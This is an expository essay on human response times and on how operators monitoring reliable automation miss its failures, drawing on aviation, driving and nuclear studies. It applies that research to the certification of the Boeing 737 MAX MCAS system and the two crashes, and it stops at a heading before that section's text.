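Response times measured in light-aircraft pilots may not apply to a professional airliner crew, because light-aircraft pilots often fly alone and may have had no autopilot training for years. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, using the kinds of emergency they had trained for. The pilots met accepted standards and differed little from one another when the emergencies took a familiar form, but they performed worse when the form was unfamiliar. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that even for the expected events, these pilots took substantially longer than the times in the FAA's guidance.

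This fits the way airlines train. A pilot who practises the same engine failure at the same point of every simulator session learns the response, and may also learn when to expect the failure. An airline can therefore have excellent training records and still know little about how long its crews need to respond to an unexpected failure on a routine flight.

*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight airline pilots with eight test pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator in Shanghai. Each pilot dealt with three events. Two, wind shear after take-off and a jammed stabilizer, set off an alert. In the third, a blockage made the airspeed readings unreliable, and the pilots had to discover this themselves.

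| Event | Airline pilots, mean (seconds) | Test pilots, mean (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with alert | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Jammed stabilizer, with alert | 4.86 | 5.54 |
| Unreliable airspeed | 42.63 | 23.38 |

With an alert, the two groups were about equally fast. The airline pilots had the faster average time for the stabilizer, although the difference could have been due to chance. So test pilots don't seem to have faster reflexes, but they were much better at recognising a problem without an alert. An analysis that uses test pilots' times for airline crews is therefore weakest when there is no alert.

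The alerted times are also less reassuring than they seem, because the wind shear average of 4.05 seconds is almost the same as the assumed four seconds. If the times were spread evenly around their average, about half the airline pilots would miss a four-second deadline, even though they were responding to a clear warning with a practised action. Most would miss it for the stabilizer. The airspeed times are harder to interpret because they were measured until the pilot had levelled the aircraft, so they include flying time as well as thinking time. Each group had only eight pilots, and all of them knew that the session would include unexpected events.

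There is less data from real flights, but it suggests longer response times. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports flight recorder data from eight take-offs that crews abandoned on the runway. Reaction times ranged from 4.1 to 9.2 seconds and averaged 6.5. Because these were incidents, slow responses may be over-represented. The article also cites David Woods, who studies complex human-machine systems at Ohio State University. He thinks pilots respond faster in simulators than in real events, and that a response of 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might double in the air. If he is right, simulator times are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

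### Drivers asked to take back control

A driver whose car has been steering itself faces a similar task, usually with much less time. Researchers call the interval between the car's request to take control and the driver's response the take-over time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

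A car on a motorway is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when a stopped lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the car needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves 84 metres, or 2.8 seconds, for the driver to respond. A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds stops about three metres short of the lorry, but one who takes a second longer hits it at nearly 70 km/h.

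Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied the other extreme, in which drivers were under no pressure to hurry. In a simulator at motorway speed, 26 drivers took back control when the car prompted them. Their median response time was about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. The slowest times don't show that those drivers couldn't respond faster, since nothing on the road required them to. But a designer who plans an unhurried handover around the median would still leave many drivers without enough time.

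Most of these experiments measure take-over time up to the moment the driver touches the wheel, brakes or steers. A driver can reach for the wheel out of habit, before finishing the steps of recognising and deciding. To steer safely, the driver also has to know how fast the car is going, whether the next lane is free and why the automated driving ended, and may have to look in several places to find out. Similarly, half of the pilots with the runaway trim had done something within 7 seconds, but it took 23.5 seconds for half of them to take the action that fixed the problem. A take-over time measured to the driver's first action is therefore closer to a lower limit on the time required.

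Some hazards develop too quickly for anyone to respond. Sherry and Bashatah examined crashes of cars with automated functions, including ten rear-end collisions with usable data. In three, the driver could have avoided the crash by braking harder. In the other seven, they judged that intervention was impossible, because the car would have had to decelerate at more than 0.7 g after the hazard appeared. Crash records omit the occasions when a driver braked in time, so these figures don't show how often drivers succeed. But the seven crashes are examples of a kind of hazard for which a safety case should give the driver no credit, however alert the driver is.

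### Minutes instead of seconds in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers mostly avoid counting on an operator to respond within seconds. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times before a plant's design may rely on an operator's safety-related action. It sets separate times for diagnosing the event and carrying out the action, so that a slow diagnosis isn't overlooked because the action itself, such as moving a switch, is quick. If the plant would be in danger before the total time has passed, the designer has to provide an automatic system.

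The NRC's NUREG-1852 (2007) covers a narrower case, the actions that staff take by hand during a fire, such as walking to a valve and closing it. The plant has to demonstrate that a crew can do the job in the time available, with time to spare. The extra time is needed because a demonstration can't reproduce everything that might slow people down in a real fire, such as smoke, and because other crews may be slower than the one that took part.

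Many countries also follow a 30-minute convention. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about half an hour. Like the four seconds, the number is round and somewhat arbitrary. But if the 30 minutes is too long, the error costs money for automatic equipment that an operator might have made unnecessary, whereas if the four seconds is too short, it can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

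The lognormal formula gives a rough estimate of how much a time margin raises the success rate, since that rate depends only on σ and the ratio of the time available to the median response time.

| Time available ÷ median time required | Success if σ = 0.6 | Success if σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% |

Under the 30-minute convention, a crew with a median response time of ten minutes would have a ratio of allowed time to median response time of 3. A pilot with the 8.5-second median from the first roll failure and a four-second deadline would have a ratio of less than 0.5.

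Long time allowances help most when people use them to check their work. The NRC's simulator crews who missed the deadline for emergency cooling nominally had enough time, but were too busy to recheck their instruments.

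## Why people monitoring reliable automation miss its failures

Having plenty of time to respond doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The reactor crews in the NRC's study knew they were in an emergency, but a person watching an autopilot or an automatic control system usually isn't in one. The equipment works correctly for months and then fails once, and the safety argument depends on the person noticing the failure.

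Psychologists have found several reasons why people miss failures in reliable automation. Attention fades during a long watch, other work competes for it, and a long run of correct operation makes checking seem like wasted effort. Someone who does notice a failure may still struggle to work out what has happened or to act, because people who aren't controlling a process lose track of its state and get out of practice at running it.

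### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people sustain attention. In his clock test, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Participants also became slower to report the double steps they did notice. Later researchers found a similar decline in people guarding computer networks against intruders, operating partly automated trains and monitoring industrial processes.

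In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, concluded from research of this kind that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge wrote that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible" and that a plant needs alarms with sound to do it. The clock test alone doesn't support a claim that strong, since people still detected most of the signals after a 10% drop. But the double steps came often enough for Mackworth to measure a change within two hours, while a reliable control system may give its operator nothing to find all year.

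Adding an alarm creates the same monitoring problem again, because somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Companies often require operators to keep a written log of readings so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a developing fault from an operator who is paying attention. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and an automatic controller holds its level steady by letting in more liquid. The level reading stays normal until the inlet valve is fully open and the controller can no longer make up for the leak. An operator who checks the level every minute sees no sign of trouble until then, by which time the leak may be large. Bainbridge proposes that the automation also monitor for unusual movements, such as an inlet valve that keeps opening further.

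### Competing tasks and learned trust

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency, in which people monitored automation while doing other tasks. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some of them, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

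For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, participants detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

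So these people were able to see and understand the failures but had moved their attention elsewhere. That seems at odds with the clock test, in which people got worse even though watching was their only job. One likely reason for the difference is that the flight sessions lasted only half an hour. A malfunction on a simulated instrument panel may also be easier to see than a double step of a pointer.

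In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability, and their constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people miss more failures when automation gets more reliable. Its result fits the idea that people settle into a habit of how often to look and keep to it until something gives them a reason to change. If they settle on looking less often at more reliable automation, they will miss more of its failures. Other researchers have found signs of such a trade-off with alerting systems.

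Trust in automation also has much longer to develop at work than in a laboratory. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who uses it ten times a day encounters a failure about every 100 days. If engineers halve the failure rate, that becomes about every 200 days, and a new employee could use the system for half a year without seeing it fail.

### The design paradox

A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, plus the job of checking the automation. Bainbridge points out the contradiction in installing automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, the operator can't check each decision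 as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over manual control is even harder. Experienced operators make few adjustments and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator may perform like a beginner after years of monitoring. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy control.

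Knowledge of the current situation fades as well. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation without warning gets no such preparation, and takeovers usually happen because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

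Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995. They gave people an expert system, a program that advises from stored rules, for a navigation task, and then the system failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

This suggested a compromise in which designers automate only part of a task so that the person stays involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the hope that a medium degree of automation would bring most of the benefit without the loss of awareness and skill, but notes that few studies had tested this systematically and that their results were mixed. For example, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested various ways of dividing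 a changing control task between person and computer, and its results don't fit a simple pattern.

### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Their term "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder, refers to a trade-off: more automation improves results and reduces workload while it works, but people do worse when it fails.

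They count a system as more automated if the machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. In a hospital, for example, software might only draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the infusion pump.

The group calculated a rank correlation for each experiment. The correlation is 1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsened with every step.

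| What the experiments measured | Overall rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The harm was most likely when automation helped people choose an action as well as analyse information. A display that combines several readings into a clear picture therefore seems safer to rely on than one that also recommends which valve to close.

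These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. An engineer can't get a number for a safety calculation from a correlation of −0.34, because it doesn't show whether operators will miss 10% of failures or 60%. In the second row, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the whole task by hand, so that row is better evidence about taking over than about noticing a subtle error. Results also varied a great deal between experiments. In one, performance after a breakdown got worse with every step up in automation, and in another there was no trend.

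### How better automation can leave more failures uncorrected

A safety argument that relies on a person to catch the automation's failures depends on two rates:

uncorrected failures per use = failure rate of the automation × share of failures the person misses

The figures below are illustrative.

| Automation fails | Person misses | Uncorrected failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 1,000 | 20% | 2 |
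| 1 use in 2,000 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 use in 2,000 | 40% | 2 |
| 1 use in 2,000 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 use in 5,000 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 use in 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

Suppose the automation fails once in 1,000 uses and the person monitoring it misses 20% of the failures, so 2 failures in 10,000 uses go uncorrected. Engineers then halve the failure rate. If they still assume the person misses 20%, they calculate 1 uncorrected failure in 10,000 uses for the safety case. But if the person now checks less often and misses half the failures, the actual rate is 2.5 in 10,000, which is higher than before the improvement and two and a half times the rate in the safety case.

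This effect is limited because no one can miss more than 100% of failures. Halving the failure rate increases the number of uncorrected failures only if the miss rate more than doubles. If a person initially misses 20% of failures, automation that fails less than one-fifth as often leaves fewer uncorrected failures even if the person stops monitoring it altogether. The arithmetic is a reason not to assume that a person will catch the same share of failures in a new system as in the old one, but it isn't a reason to avoid reliable automation.

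A human monitor's miss rate depends on how often the automation has failed in the past, so the two may not be independent layers even if they have separate sensors and no shared wiring. An analyst who looks only for shared equipment won't find this dependence.

The share of failures a person misses can also rise when they are just as attentive as before. Engineers tend to fix the failures they know about, which are often the ones that were easy to see. For example, a person who catches every obvious failure and no subtle ones would miss 20% of the failures in a system with 80 obvious and 20 subtle ones. If an upgrade removed 50 of the obvious failures, the same person would miss 40%.

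Measuring the miss rate directly is slow. If automation fails once in 2,000 uses, a company needs about 100,000 uses to collect 50 failures. It will also never hear about missed failures that did no harm. Researchers save time by making automation fail more often than it would in service, as Beringer and Harris did with their pilots. Frequent failures probably keep people more alert than they would be at work, so the miss rates from such experiments may be too low.

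### Whether the results apply to experts at work

Most participants in the laboratory studies were not professionals using equipment they knew. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, because few existed at the time.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tried to fill this gap by studying trained operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulation. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised procedure system, whose level of automation ranged from none to high. Crews with more automation did no worse when a valve failed to close, and their awareness of the situation improved on the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the results did not support the lumberjack model and that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

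Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the study, the valve had failed but the procedure system still worked. They also argued that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, when it should have tested whether they knew the current values, such as whether a valve was open. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did point to problems of being out of the loop, and the critics thought these ratings deserved more weight.

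In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about method. In a separate reply to another critic, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a complex system. They would rather study complex systems directly and draw design principles from what they find.

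The criticism about the valve seems to me the strongest of the five when a safety argument relies on people to catch the automation's own failures, because the nuclear study didn't test whether they would. The study is still useful evidence that a good aid need not make crews worse at handling faults in the plant.

Accident reports suggest the opposite. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation investigators often name lost awareness as a possible cause. But such reports, like car crash records, leave out the successes. Earlier findings on cars are also mixed about whether drivers look away from the road more when the car does part of the driving (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

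### Complacency and blame

Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who study complacency with a flight simulation, define it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By this definition, every missed failure counts as complacency, whatever the person was doing at the time, even though the word suggests a fault of character. An investigator therefore can't use complacency in this sense to explain why someone missed a failure.

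Checking reliable equipment less often can be a sensible use of time. If each check takes ten seconds and the automation fails once in 1,000 uses, a person who checks every use spends about 2 hours 47 minutes checking per failure. If it fails once in 2,000 uses, that rises to more than five and a half hours. An operator who also has to manage fuel and steer an aircraft may do more good by attending to those tasks.

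Five and a half hours is worth spending to prevent a fatal accident, but it may be too much to spend on preventing a spoiled batch of paint. Operators rarely know the failure rate, though, and they seldom choose their other duties. To show that someone was careless, an investigator would first have to work out how often a sensible person with the same workload would have looked. Even a person who looked that often would miss some failures that began and did their damage between checks.

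*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects more broadly that the discipline treats variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control. It calls this variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the discipline's usual solutions would work. The objection about blame changes a safety case less than it might seem to, though. A missed failure does as much damage whether the operator was sensible or careless, so the engineer has to count both cases. The objection does change the remedy, since disciplining operators won't help if the workload is the cause.

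### Remedies

Telling people to stay alert is easy but seems to be a weak safeguard, because Mackworth's participants already knew that watching was their whole job and their accuracy still declined.

Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term. Rotating staff every half-hour would shorten watches, but Bainbridge's operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so a relief operator may be alert and still not know what is normal that day. Feedback is also hard to provide, because a supervisor can't tell operators which failures they missed if nobody else noticed them.

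Removing competing tasks worked well in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. But an employer may find it hard to justify paying someone only to watch, and vigilance would probably decline again over a full shift.

Training helps more with the later steps than with noticing a failure. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't practical. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute, because people don't understand or remember much of it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge bases these arguments on an understanding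 of skill and reports no measured reduction in missed failures.

Some experimental evidence supports inserting failures on purpose, since people detected more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. She cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

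Simulating a fault on the display avoids part of this difficulty, because the automation itself keeps working properly. It also lets the supervisor give feedback, because the time of each simulated fault is known. With one test a week and a real failure every 200 days, operators would see about 28 tests for each real failure. They would therefore have to treat every fault as real, and the site would have to ensure that responding to a test did no harm.

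Designers can also make failures easier to see. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) reports that transparency, where the automation shows the basis for its proposals, had benefits in an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than degrade gradually. For failures that do their damage within seconds, she argued that a system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, instead of relying on the operator. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the system.

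## Pilot recognition and the Boeing 737 MAX certification

The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 had many signs that something was wrong. As each aircraft took off, the captain's stick shaker started vibrating the control column to warn that the wings were close to losing lift, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The crews had difficulty recognising which fault they had and which procedure would stop it. The fault had been rated "major" partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would do this promptly, and that rating allowed a system that could push the nose down to depend on a single sensor.

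### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing countered this by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down.

According to the NTSB, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS began another five seconds later.

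The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) points out that the version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker uses two. The sensors are exposed, and the committee cites a count of at least 140 cases on US aircraft since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment damaged one. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS was vulnerable because a sensor that falsely read high would make it push the nose down repeatedly.

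### What a "major" rating allows

Aviation regulators require failures with worse effects to be rarer. The table uses the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for manufacturers. The last column applies them to an imaginary fleet that flies a million hours a year.

| Class | Effect | Most frequent rate allowed, per flight hour | In the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
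| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or so much work that nobody can rely on the crew to do it properly | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

The limit of one in a billion goes back to British rules for Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. The regulator later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion hours.

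Boeing certified the MAX under the FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, which required major failures to be "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". The FAA did not formally add a "hazardous" class until 2024, but Boeing was already using it. The numerical limits have not changed since Concorde.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". A "hazardous" rating would have cut the permitted frequency by a factor of 100, and a "catastrophic" rating by a factor of 10,000. A "catastrophic" rating would also have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor, because FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing's assessment did not put MCAS in a class that required redundant features such as a second sensor.

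The rating also affects how much work a manufacturer has to do. Under the current guidance, a good service record on similar equipment is usually enough to show that a major failure is rare, but a hazardous or catastrophic failure normally calls for a detailed safety analysis.

A "major" rating that depends on the crew implies a figure for how reliable they are, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the class allows, and that the aircraft is lost whenever the crew fail to deal with it. To keep losses to one in a billion hours, the share of occasions on which the crew may fail is

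0.000000001 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a thousand times stricter than the usual credit for a plant operator. If the fault is rarer, the pilots can be less reliable, so at one fault in 10 million hours they could fail one time in 100. Manufacturers don't have to state such a figure, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

The severity classes are also partly circular. A failure counts as hazardous if it overloads the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them, so an engineer who rates a failure as major has already decided that the crew will cope.

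### The four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS in a simulator:

1. Pilots will readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Counteracting it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots will act immediately to relieve any heavier force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
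4. Pilots will follow the procedures they have learned by heart to deal with the failure.

Together, the four assumptions cover most of the response sequence. The first includes recognising the problem, the second concerns acting, and the third is that pilots respond with hardly any delay. The fourth is that they choose the right procedure, which they can do only if they have identified the fault.

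Boeing used the same assumptions for flight-control failures on all its models, and they agreed with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA advised manufacturers to assume that pilots would relieve heavy control forces at once, so that the forces would not last for any significant time.

Boeing expected pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the trim motor drives the stabilizer towards its limit. The pilot holds the column firmly, disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on, and flips two cutout switches that disconnect the motor. From then on, the crew trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently. It ran for up to about ten seconds at a time, stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, and started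 again after a pause.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots had three signs of trouble: the trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose went down.

Boeing told the NTSB that these simulator tests did not include a failed angle-of-attack sensor because they concerned the pilots' response to the stabilizer movement, regardless of its cause. On the real flights, the same false reading that set off MCAS also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong. Alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's readings disagreed. The pilots had the same three signs as in the simulator, but among warnings that pointed to other problems and checklists. A stick shaker normally means that the pilot should lower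 the nose, but MCAS was already lowering it too far.

The sensor was therefore a common cause, like the stuck gauge on the fuel tank. Boeing's tests couldn't reveal this because they never included a failed sensor.

The MAX was supposed to have an "AOA disagree" alert for the sensor fault itself as a standard feature. But the magazine Business Jet Traveler reports that the House committee found the alert did not work on about 80% of MAX aircraft.

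Boeing's engineers came close to finding the problem in June 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a meeting discussed whether a falsely high reading could set off MCAS. They concluded that they did not need to redesign it, because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting and MCAS was small in comparison. The warnings from those other systems later made the fault harder to recognise.

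Boeing had also changed MCAS that spring. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the change let MCAS move the stabilizer further and operate in more flight conditions, and that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments. The NTSB's account is slightly more favorable to Boeing, noting that pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator and that the rating stayed the same. The accounts are compatible because Boeing rechecked how the aircraft handled but did not repeat its analysis of what single and multiple failures could do.

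Boeing did not think that repeated MCAS activation was worse than a single activation. Indonesian accident investigators later tested this in a MAX simulator and found that after two activations with no correction from the pilot, the control column was too heavy to move.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence as early as 2012 that a pilot could be slow to respond to a runaway stabilizer. In an email of 1 November that year, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing engineer described simulator tests of the failure during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn. One pilot, with the help of "teamwork", recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the condition catastrophic.

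The engineer was right to ask whether trained pilots would respond fast enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would be too slow. From 2015 to 2018, six internal Boeing documents repeated, in almost the same words, that the failure was hazardous with a typical reaction time of about four seconds and catastrophic with more than ten, because the pilot could not then stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit. Boeing issued the last of these documents in June 2018, when airlines were already flying the MAX.

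Boeing told the committee it could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he first heard of the slow response in 2020, while preparing for his interview with committee staff. The committee accepted that no rule had required Boeing to share the result, but argued that there should be one.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, treat the test as proof that Boeing knew its assumption was unsafe. The test is good evidence that people at Boeing knew a slow response was possible. It is weak evidence of how long airline pilots take to respond, because it comes from two pilots in an unusual manoeuvre. It also isn't exactly comparable with the "major" rating, which covered normal flight. The wind-up turn belongs to a wider range of conditions in which Boeing rated even the four-second response as hazardous.

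Still, if one of two test pilots needs more than ten seconds, it makes sense to test more pilots. The committee describes the same two results being repeated from one document to the next and mentions no tests of other pilots.

Boeing's "hazardous" rating in that manoeuvre also depended on "pilot training to recognize the runaway". Yet in March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. Most MAX pilots did not learn that the system existed until after the first crash.

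### Three flights

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with flight-recorder data from three flights. Two were consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft with different crews. The first landed safely, and the second, flight 610, crashed into the Java Sea. The third was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia. On all three, the left sensor read too high and MCAS started once the flaps were up.

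| What Boeing assumed | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots re-trim immediately | Crew countered the first movement and several more | Crew countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabilizer | Yes, after several movements | No sign of this in the NTSB's account | Apparently, after the second movement |
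| Pilots use the cutout switches | Yes, after briefly turning the motor back on | No use of the switches in the NTSB's account | Yes, but the motor was apparently on again before the crash |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The crew of flight 610 repeatedly did what the third assumption required. Each time they re-trimmed, they relieved the heavy force on the column, which was one of the signs Boeing expected them to recognise, and then MCAS began again. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS cannot operate with the flaps out, but their manual did not include this information. They retracted the flaps, and the nose-down movements resumed and continued for about six minutes.

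On flight 302, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped. That was about 12 seconds after it started, three times the four seconds Boeing assumed, although he may have pulled on the column sooner. After MCAS moved the stabilizer a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

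The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim switches about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was probably connected again. The NTSB does not explain why. Reconnecting it would have restored the crew's electric trim, but it also let MCAS move the stabilizer, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they are enough to reject a failure rate of one in 10,000, the highest rate compatible with the "major" class in the calculation above. At that rate, if the flights were independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three would be about three in 100 million. Other crews might have handled the same fault without it becoming known, but two losses would match a rate of one in 10,000 only if there had been about 20,000 such cases in less than two years of airline service.

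### A warning between the accidents

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told pilots to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure, and to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight, if the stabilizer moved unexpectedly and they noticed any of several other listed signs, such as the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts. The directive did not mention MCAS.

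The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from a draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when recognising a runaway mattered more than working out what was wrong with MCAS. This argument has some merit, because the cutout switches stop the motor whatever is driving it.

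Mica Endsley, who ran the 1995 navigation experiment with Kiris, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. She argued that a long list of possible signs did not help pilots diagnose the fault, and that the signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training on MCAS.

Flight 302 crashed four months after the directive. Its crew used the cutout switches, a step the crew of flight 610 did not reach according to the NTSB's account, so the warning may have helped them. But the aircraft was already out of trim by then, and the directive's list of signs could not help them correct that.

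### The case for relying on the crew

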